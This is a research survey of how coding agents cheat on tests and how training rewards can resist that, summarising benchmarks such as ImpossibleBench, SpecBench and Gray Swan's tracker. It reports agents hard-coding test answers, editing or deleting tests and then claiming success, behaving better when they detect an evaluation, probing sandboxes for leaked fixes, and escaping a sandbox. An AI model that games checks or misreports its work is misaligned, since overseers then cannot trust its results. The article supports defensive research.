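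Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the test files, which was the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated, though it didn't prevent special-casing.

Allowing several submissions, with feedback, involved a similar trade-off. Averaged over all the models, it raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

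These rates don't predict how often an agent special-cases tests in ordinary work, where most tests are correct. In *EvilGenie*, for example, GPT-5 hard-coded answers mainly on the few problems with faulty tests.

### Newer models, and whether they notice the test

The models in ImpossibleBench are more than a year old. More recent experiments with visible tests still find a lot of cheating, particularly when agents are given instructions that encourage it. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams that shared a record of submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

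Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In *Countdown-Code*, a small number of cheating examples in the training data had a lasting effect on some models, whereas Vaid's agents were influenced just by seeing an example, without being trained on it.

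A newer difficulty is that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat (a honeypot). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

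This result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it gives a reason to doubt low cheating rates. Across peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But when asked to speed up some code in a separate task, Fable 5.2 moved work outside the part the grader timed and tuned its program to the evaluation inputs. Such tuning is close to special-casing, and the task had no planted trap for the model to recognise.

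In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the same paper, cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed what the model did. The audits cover many kinds of behaviour, so the 43% is not specific to coding tasks.

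Records of ordinary work avoid this problem because nobody has staged an evaluation for the agent to notice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted one that kept failing, then reported the conversion as complete. Some agents disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. In these cases, agents altered the tests or misreported the result. The study gives no separate rate for special-casing.

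### Thirty systems and two sets of tests

Agents can pass *SpecBench* (May 2026) honestly, unlike ImpossibleBench, but doing so takes a lot of code. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build 30 systems from written specifications. The reference versions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

Tasks have an average of 59 visible tests, which check features one at a time, and 93 held-out tests, which combine them. For a SQL database, the visible tests check selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results separately, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and the reference programs pass both sets of tests.

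The team ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent, OpenCode, with several other models, in about 2,000 runs total. Nearly all combinations scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones.

The worst gaps were larger in larger systems. The largest gap was 21 points in systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points in systems over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size alone explains only about a fifth of the variation, though, and some large systems divide neatly into parts that an agent can build separately. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

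The most extreme special-casing came from Codex when it was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table. Instead of analysing the program it received, Codex's compiler computed a hash (a short code) from the program's text, looked up the hash in the table, and produced instructions that printed the stored output.

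The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler, which was still far from complete. The table below compares the two and includes Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in a separate project under human supervision.

| Program | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |
| Earlier honest attempt | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
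| Claude's C Compiler | 186,000 | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The task has only 46 visible tests, few enough that the table is the shorter program. At about 63 lines per test, the table would roughly match the length of the honest attempt at 125 tests and that of the 50,000-line reference compiler at 790. Adding a few dozen visible tests would therefore not have made the honest program the easier way to a high score.

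Few failures were this deliberate. On the SQL task, agents tended to write separate code for each feature, with no shared record of the available columns. A query that joined employees to departments and then grouped them by department failed because the grouping code couldn't find the columns the join had added. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

This resembles the student and GenProg repairs that passed one set of tests and failed another. It can happen without the agent recognising any tested input, because the agent fixes whatever makes the visible tests fail, and faults in the connections between features never make them fail.

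### When wider tests help

To cover combinations of features that the visible tests missed, Zhao and colleagues added tests in two stages, ending with combinations about as hard as those in the held-out tests. They left the held-out tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that wider tests help when the agent can do the work but has had no sign that the work is needed. On the compiler, whose parts depend closely on one another, the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. The SQL result needs some caution because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points.

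Claude's C Compiler was developed against a much larger suite of more than 900 C programs that engineers use to check real compilers, and it passed them all. On SpecBench, its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for the autonomous agents that used the AIDE search method. Nearly all its failures were on invalid programs, which the development suite did not include. For example, it accepted programs that define the same variable twice in the same scope or use `break` outside a loop, both of which a C compiler should reject.

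The 14.5 points probably understate the problem. SpecBench has 299 held-out tests for the compiler, but 150 of them come from the suite that the compiler's developers had used, so they weren't really held out. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two-thirds of the other 149.

### How selection can act like training

The search program running Codex, rather than Codex itself, chose to submit the lookup table instead of the honest compiler. In SpecBench, an outer program calls the coding agent repeatedly and chooses which version to develop further. This run used the AIDE search method, which picks the most promising version so far, has the agent improve or debug it, and runs the visible tests on the result. The table scored 97% on those tests and the honest compiler 53%, so AIDE kept the table.

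The agent's model doesn't change during such a search, but the test score determines which programs survive, much as a reward determines which programs a policy learns to write. Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of being a lookup table that outscores every legitimate program. A search that keeps the best of 50 independent versions then has a 39% chance of ending with such a table, and one that keeps the best of 100 has a 63% chance. A real search builds later versions on earlier ones, so a trick in one version can also spread to all the later ones.

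The SpecBench results partly support this. More search steps never eliminated the typical gap, and the worst gaps often grew. But the choice of search method had no consistent effect. Codex got its best held-out scores with AIDE, while OpenCode had its largest gap with it. A longer search also gives an agent more chances to find a good design, but whether it finds one depends on how well the visible tests distinguish good designs from bad ones.

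In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier version of the project, which studied agents that speed up code for graphics processors. The agents optimised one routine in isolation, and the researchers then measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The difference between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The team counted every speed-up that failed to carry over as hacking, though some were surely real improvements to a routine that took up little of the total training time.

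The researchers also had the agent pause and review its own work for signs of hacking. When it did this after each new best score, the hacking rate on this task fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of problems, the same review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Unlike training, selection doesn't make the model more likely to write a lookup table for the next task, even when the search ends with one. That changes if a developer trains a model on the winning programs. This happened with the patch containing a table of answers, which Rajan found in another model's training data.

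### Cheating outside the program

Most recent comparisons of leading models cover more than special-casing. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks results from its safety tests. The reward hacking section gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the scenarios and lists further results.

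| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but the agent wrote no program and copied no test answers, so Gray Swan's cheating rates can't be used as rates of special-casing.

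The tracker is more useful for showing how far apart current models are. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. Differences among the models near the top are less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Results also depend on the choice of scenarios, and the same model cheated in about 30% of runs on peralice's benchmark. If newer models do behave better when they recognise a test, a public benchmark may understate how often they cheat.

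### Looking up the answer

An agent can also pass a test suite by finding somebody else's solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied how often agents try this on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Each agent received the code from before a real fix and had to work out what to change. Nine models attempted each task three times.

Gui had made sure that there was nothing to find. The agents had no network access, the project's recorded history stopped before the fix, and they could read files but not edit them. The study therefore counts attempts to find the answer, none of which could succeed. Gui sorts them into three levels:

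1. The agent looks for later versions of the project through ordinary commands or on the internet.
2. It searches the internal storage of Git, the system that records a project's history, for versions that no longer have a name.
3. It searches the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probes the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

Eight of the nine models made such attempts, some far more often than others. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made them on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code had only one recorded search on those tasks, a check of installed packages that Gui considers a normal part of the job. Models usually made these attempts after an honest effort had stalled. The two tasks with no attempts were small, and one only required a file type label in FFmpeg.

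In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in Linux. It reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole project and revert it to an earlier version, so the real fix might still be stored in the copy. It searched there, tried to reach the Linux website, and looked for another copy of the code on the machine. When all of this failed, it settled on its own plan.

The highest level includes some fairly innocent behaviour. For example, listing the system's code libraries counts as a search beyond the project, although a programmer might do it for other reasons. The transcripts are better evidence than the counts, because in several of them the model wrote down what it was looking for.

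Claude Opus 4.8 had the cleanest record, with only the same package check. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer read future versions of a project, as earlier ones did. Cursor's audit casts doubt on that, since the same model often retrieved published fixes there. Cursor's tasks were public and the fixes were on the web, whereas Gui's 60 runs with this model used unpublished tasks in a sealed sandbox, so a model's record in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in the other.

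Gui didn't test OpenAI's models, which were incompatible with the software that ran the agents. OpenAI's models can also game tests. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from an offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

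Gui thinks models learned the searching as a shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, because developers often build such environments by copying a project's full history, and a model that found the fix there would have earned the reward. But the study observed models only after training, so it can't show how they learned to search. They could also have picked up the habit from programmers, who check whether somebody has already fixed a bug.

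Copying a fix and special-casing the tests need different remedies, because held-out tests can catch special-casing but not a copied fix that is correct. Removing the fix from the environment makes searching for it pointless, but Gui's agents kept searching. Other audits that Gui cites had more success with prompts that named the forbidden sources.

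## Test rewards that memorised answers cannot pass

A trainer can stop lookup tables from passing by choosing the test inputs after the model has written its program, but programs with bugs or shortcuts may still pass. Sorting a list of numbers is a convenient example because everyone agrees on the right answer.

Suppose the prompt contains three tests: `[3, 1, 2]` should give `[1, 2, 3]`, `[5, 4]` should give `[4, 5]`, and an empty list should stay empty. This program passes them all:

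```
def sort(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]
    if xs == [5, 4]: return [4, 5]
    return xs
```

### Drawing the inputs afterwards

The simplest improvement is to draw the test inputs after the model has finished writing. The trainer generates, say, 20 random lists, runs the submitted program and a trusted reference solution on each, and gives the reward only if all the outputs match. In GRPO, it makes sense to wait until every program in the group is finished and then draw one set of lists, so that all the programs are tested on the same inputs.

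There are 10^15 lists of five numbers from 1 to 1,000, so no table can hold more than a tiny fraction of them. Some wrong programs still pass. In Python, `sorted(set(xs))` sorts a list but also drops repeated numbers. Only about 1% of these random lists contain a repeat, so the program passes all 20 tests about 82% of the time.

Redrawing the test lists still makes this bug less harmful in training. A fixed suite with no repeated numbers would reward the program on every attempt. With redrawn lists, the program sometimes fails, and its average reward is 0.82, compared with 1 for a correct program. Training can therefore gradually remove the bug if the policy also writes correct programs.

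Which wrong programs get caught also depends on how the test inputs are generated. If the numbers run from 1 to 10, about 70% of lists contain a repeat, so `sorted(set(xs))`, which drops repeats, almost never passes. But a program that ignores minus signs, and so puts −5 after 3, passes every time if the generator never produces a negative number.

### Checking properties instead of answers

Comparing outputs requires a reference solution, which many tasks lack. A property-based test instead checks conditions that every correct output must satisfy. It consists of a property, a generator of valid inputs and an oracle that decides whether the program passed (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*).

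Checking that the output is in order is an obvious test for sorting, but a program that always returns an empty list passes it. The table adds conditions until only the right answer satisfies them all.

| Properties of the output | Wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|
| In order | Always returns an empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | Returns a zero for every number |
| In order, same distinct numbers | Drops repeats |
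| In order, same length, same distinct numbers | Turns `[1, 1, 2]` into `[1, 2, 2]` |
| In order, each number as often as in the input | None, on the lists tested |

Checking the properties in the last row is as strict as comparing the output with a reference solution, because only one output satisfies them for each list of numbers. The test still checks them only on the lists that the generator draws.

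Real properties are often much weaker. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) found that human-written properties for a library of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, caught an average of 31.7% of planted faults. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that properties written by language models are often false or trivial, such as a check that a result has the right type.

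Model-written properties can still find real bugs. Naziri and colleagues ran two model-based tools on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's reports, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest.

*Option-GRPO* (2026) uses property-based tests as a training reward for programs that call unfamiliar software libraries. A program earns 0.5 if it runs but returns nothing, 0.7 if its output has the expected type, and 1.0 if it passes the property tests. These check type, shape and whether the same input always gives the same output. A sorting program that returns its input unchanged would pass all of these checks. The reward also tests edge cases and conditions taken from the library's source code, and only those tests could catch such a program.

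### Comparing outputs on related inputs

Sometimes nobody knows the exact output or can state enough properties to pin it down. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) recommends metamorphic testing for such programs. A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes accordingly. Sorting satisfies these relations:

- Shuffling the input doesn't change the output.
- Subtracting 1,000 from every number in the input subtracts 1,000 from every number in the output.
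- Joining the list to a copy of itself doubles the length of the output.

Subtraction turns positive numbers into negative ones, so it exposes the program that ignores minus signs even if the generator draws only positive numbers. Doubling the list exposes the program that drops repeats. But a program that sorts from largest to smallest satisfies all the relations, and so does one that always returns an empty list.

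An ordinary test, such as checking that `[2, 1]` gives `[1, 2]`, rules out both. But if the model can see that test, it can hard-code the answer and return an empty list for every other input, which satisfies the relations on nearly every random list. Metamorphic tests therefore need to be combined with property checks or redrawn inputs.

The renamed train puzzles that Helff and colleagues used were also metamorphic tests. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) builds a GRPO reward from metamorphic relations, though for reasoning about rules rather than for code. Some of its changes to a problem should keep the answer the same and others should change it, so a model can't earn full reward by always giving the same answer.

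### Scoring the tests

Mutation testing plants small faults in copies of a correct program and scores a test suite by the share of these altered copies that fail at least one test.

Suppose a sorting program has four altered copies. One sorts in reverse, one never moves the last number, one drops repeats, and one uses `>=` instead of `>` to decide whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. The three tests in the prompt catch the copy that sorts in reverse and the one that never moves the last number, for a score of 50%. Adding `[2, 1, 2]` also catches the copy that drops repeats. No test with plain numbers can catch the change to `>=`, because swapping two equal numbers does not change the output.

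No procedure can identify all such harmless changes, but they are usually a small share of the total, according to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026). The score is also of little use unless the planted faults resemble real bugs.

The four visible tests now catch every altered copy of the function that a test can catch, but a lookup table with four entries still passes them. A trainer would therefore combine mutation testing with hidden or newly drawn inputs.

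The mutation score can also be used as a reward to train a model that writes tests. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gave 80% of the weight to the mutation score and 20% to the share of tests that the reference solution passed, with a bonus for small suites. Its 4-billion-parameter model caught 49.9% of planted faults with an average of 2.6 tests per function. The strongest earlier method based on reinforcement learning caught 31.3% with 4.7 tests.

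Huang and colleagues also estimated how many tests a function needs before more tests add little. The median for 100 functions was three, but the number ranged from one to fourteen, and neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted it. A trainer who uses the same number of tests for every task will probably have too few for some.

### Training a model to break programs

Planted faults may not match the mistakes that a particular policy makes. Adversarial test writing instead rewards a model for writing tests that the policy's own programs fail. The model could cheat by giving an absurd expected answer that no program would produce, so the trainer needs a way to recognise wrong tests.

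*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and unit tests. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Each program's reward is the number of trusted tests from the dataset that it passes, and a program counts as correct if it passes them all.

A generated test earns its reward as follows:

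- If every correct program passes it, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose ten of the 16 sorting programs are correct, four drop repeats, and two return the list unchanged.

| Generated test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
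| `[2, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2, 2]` | 10 | 0 | +6 |
| `[2, 1]` gives `[1, 2]` | 10 | 4 | +2 |
| `[1, 2]` gives `[1, 2]` | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| `[2, 1]` gives `[7]` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `[2, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2]` | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The absurd test earns no more than the trivial one, and the test whose expected answer matches a real bug's output earns the least. This protection depends on the quality of the trusted tests. If none of them contains a repeated number, the four programs that drop repeats count as correct. The reward for the best test in the table then falls from +6 to 0, because some programs counted as correct fail it. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that CURE does not need reference programs but still depends on reference tests.

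The reward comes from a calculation about picking the best of several programs by counting how many generated tests each one passes. Let p be the share of generated tests that are right, a the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. If correct programs pass all the right tests and none of the wrong ones, a correct program's average lead per test is

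μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

CURE rewards a model for writing tests that correct programs pass and wrong programs fail. After this training, wrong programs passed 36.5% of correct tests (those with the right expected output) and 9.1% of incorrect ones, compared with 42.2% and 14.7% under a simpler reward that checked only whether correct programs passed. At CURE's rates, a correct program will pass more tests than a wrong one, given enough tests, as long as more than about one test in eight is correct.

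The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same model writes both the programs and the tests. If the model treats sorting as also removing repeats, its wrong tests will match its wrong programs, and b for that task could be close to 1.

In models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE raised the share of generated tests that were correct by an average of 37.8 percentage points. The share of single programs that were correct rose by 5.3 points. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points when the model wrote 16 programs and used its own tests to choose one.

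### Tests aimed at one wrong program

Test Cases Scaling (TCS), the method in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (September 2026), uses a reference solution to recognise wrong tests. The model reads a program it wrote recently and produces a test for it. In stage 1, the test earns a reward of 1 if its expected output matches the reference solution's output and the test isn't copied from the examples in the prompt. In stage 2, the program is always wrong, and the test must also make it fail.

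Training starts with stage 1 because a weak model almost never meets both conditions, so nearly every test would earn zero if both applied from the start. Stage 1 alone encourages trivial tests, such as one that sorts a list already in order. Training moves to the next stage when about 75% of the model's tests are correct.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two sets of contest problems, TACO and LiveCodeBench (LCB). "Chosen" means the model wrote 16 or 32 programs and one test for each, and the program that passed the most tests became its answer.

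| Trained to write | TACO, single | TACO, chosen | LCB, single | LCB, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.6 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Programs | 11.2 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Tests | 7.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Both | 12.3 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 27.5 |

Adding test writing to program writing improved single programs by only one or two points, but improved the choice between programs by six to nine points. The small gain in single programs makes sense because the generated tests never affected the reward for programs, which came from the dataset's own tests. In CURE's main experiments, the generated tests were also used only to reward the test writer. A reward that accepted special-cased programs before test writing was added would therefore still accept them.

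In a separate trial, Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests written by a model already trained with CURE. A 14-billion-parameter model learned from these tests about as well as from the dataset's tests.

In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) let new tests affect the reward throughout training. They argue that if a single model is rewarded for writing both programs and tests, and can see the program when it writes the tests, it can write trivial tests that its program will pass. Hiding the program prevents this but leads to generic tests. They therefore train two separate models with opposing rewards, so that the test writer can read each program before choosing its tests without being rewarded for making them easy.

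The reference solution runs on every new test. If the expected answer is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference's answer, and it discards inputs that make the reference crash. Tests that defeated earlier programs go into a collection called the Mistake Book, and stay there until the coder can pass them. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on old and new tests. For the test writer, half of the reward is the share of valid tests. The other half is

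(pass rate on old tests − pass rate on new tests + 1) / 2,

so it earns more when its new tests are harder than the old ones. If the coder passes 80% of the old tests and 20% of the new ones, this half of the formula gives 0.8.

The test writer chooses each new test in response to the current program, as in Beck's triangulation. If a program meant to sort a list returns `sorted(set(xs))`, the test writer can try `[2, 1, 2]`, which reveals that the program drops duplicates. Coding models trained this way, at three sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, did at least as well as models trained on human-written tests. That comparison measures how often the programs are correct, so it doesn't directly show how often the models special-case the tested inputs.

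A model trained to write tests can also run out of bugs to learn from. In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) replaced each program once the model could write a test that exposed its bug. They sampled new attempts from another model and kept one that passed the test writer's current test but failed the human-written ones. They preferred natural mistakes to planted ones, which might have taught the test writer to look for artificial bugs. In 37% of cases, their 7-billion-parameter test writer produced a correct test that exposed the bug, compared with 16% for an earlier method.

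### Attacking the checker before training

A trainer can also look for false positives before training rewards a model for exploiting them. Ray (2026) did this in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* by fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many deliberately awkward submissions and recording which ones it accepts. Ray compared flawed checkers with stricter versions on the same submissions.

The coding tasks were simple functions, such as reversing a string or counting vowels. The wrong programs included tables of the visible tests, programs that printed the expected answer without returning it, and endless loops. The flawed checker accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs, and the strict one accepted none.

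When the fixes were added one at a time, requiring the program to return its answer instead of printing it cut the error rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. Checking the function's name and adding a time limit made no further difference on these programs, though a time limit still stops endless loops.

The strict checker's perfect score applies only to the kinds of wrong program that Ray generated. The set included no correct programs, so the score doesn't show whether the checker would wrongly reject some. In a smaller trial with four correct programs and 16 wrong ones, both checkers accepted the correct programs, and the flawed checker also accepted all the wrong ones.

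Fuzzing takes little computing power, and Ray's experiments needed no graphics processors. It can also show how easy an exploit is to find. A search through a fixed set of submissions found an exploit within two attempts in at least 94 of 100 trials on flawed checkers for mathematical answers and for calls to software tools.

### When stricter tests reject correct programs

Several of these methods use CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems whose tests have needed repeated repairs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how AlphaCode's developers created extra tests by altering existing inputs and keeping only those for which 30 correct solutions produced the same output. The new tests and some filtering reduced the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

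Some of those tests were faulty. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) checked 122 of the problems and found that on 35, solutions labelled correct failed the tests. One cause was malformed inputs, such as a zero where the problem specified a positive whole number.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) strengthened the collection again in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. A model wrote programs that generated new inputs, and the expected outputs came from human solutions, at least two of which had to agree. On 257 problems, the new tests lowered the average share of wrong solutions accepted from 8.27% to 2.11%. They also lowered the share of supposedly correct solutions accepted from 99.99% to 89.98%.

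The second drop overstates the harm, because some of the rejected solutions were wrong. On one problem, the false positive rate fell from 20.28% to 3.00%, while the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. The team inspected the problem, concluded that it was hard and that the original tests had missed many of its subtleties, and kept the problem. Other rejections were clearly mistakes. In one case, an input broke the problem's rules, and only 48% of the correct solutions passed. In another, the inputs were so demanding that most correct solutions timed out, and only 12% passed.

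These figures predate the final filtering, in which Chambon and colleagues removed tests that too many correct solutions failed. They also dropped problems that lost more than 25% of their correct solutions or whose tests still accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. They warn that filtering too aggressively could leave mostly easy problems whose original tests were already adequate.

Training on the added correctness tests improved three models by 1.6 to 3.2 points on held-out problems from the same collection, but lowered their LiveCodeBench scores by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The team also needed tests with large inputs to measure speed, and these added about 25% to training time.

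Stricter tests can also leave more groups with no passing program, and these groups give GRPO no training signal. They cannot give the model a skill it lacks, as SpecBench showed when it tried wider tests on the C compiler.

Partial credit offers some protection against a wrong test. Zhang, Yan and colleagues gave a reward of 1.1 to a program that passed every test, −0.1 to one that passed none, and a tenth of the fraction of tests passed to any other. Suppose one of 40 tests is wrong, so that correct programs pass 39 and earn 0.0975. If a group has three correct programs and five wrong ones that pass half the tests, the wrong ones earn 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the difference into advantages of +1.29 for the correct programs and −0.77 for the wrong ones, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. But a wrong program that passes all 40 tests, including the wrong one,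 earns 1.1.

### Tasks without a reference solution

Comparing a program's output with that of one reference solution can reject correct programs, because the reference may be wrong or the task may have several right answers. For example, if the task is to sort people by age, and people of the same age can appear in any order, the comparison rejects many correct programs, while a property-based test accepts them all.

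Without a reference, a trainer can compare the model's programs with one another. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, the model writes test inputs without expected outputs, and the reward depends on how the programs behave on those inputs. *Option-GRPO* adds a bonus equal to the share of programs in the group that give the same output.

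Agreement between programs is weak evidence of correctness when they share a mistake. If five of eight programs drop repeats, each of those five gets an agreement score of 5/8 on `[2, 1, 2]` and each of the three correct programs gets 3/8, so the incorrect programs get the larger bonus.

### Proof for every input

Tests check a sample of inputs, but a machine-checked proof can cover them all. The trainer supplies a formal specification, which states in logic what the program must do, and the model submits a program with a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker, such as the one in the language Lean, verifies every step. For sorting, the specification could be:

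for every list xs, sort(xs) is in order, and each number occurs as often in sort(xs) as in xs.

These are the strictest properties from the earlier table, now applied to every list instead of a random sample. A lookup table has no valid proof, and neither does a program that fails on even one list. No program that violates the specification can therefore earn the reward, provided that the checker works and rejects proofs that rely on unproved assumptions. However, a correct program earns nothing until the model can also prove it correct.

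The specification may still leave out part of the intended function. The sorting specification above doesn't limit running time, so it accepts a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. The specification also doesn't forbid the program from deleting files while it sorts.

Another omission is the order of tied items, which can matter when the list contains records instead of numbers. Someone who sorts pupils by age may expect pupils of the same age to stay in their existing order. The altered program with `>=` breaks that order, even though its output is sorted and contains every record.

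A proof can also assume an idealised machine. Merge sort repeatedly splits a list in half, and one way to find the middle is to add the first and last positions and halve the sum. This works if whole numbers can be any size, but an ordinary 32-bit integer can't store the sum once a list has more than about a billion entries.

If the model writes its own specification, it can choose an easy one. For a sorting function, it could require only that the output be in order, then prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. A trainer can look for such gaps by trying to prove that known wrong programs meet the specification, but this finds only the omissions that somebody thinks to test for. For a database or a compiler, the intended function may be described only in many pages of ordinary prose.
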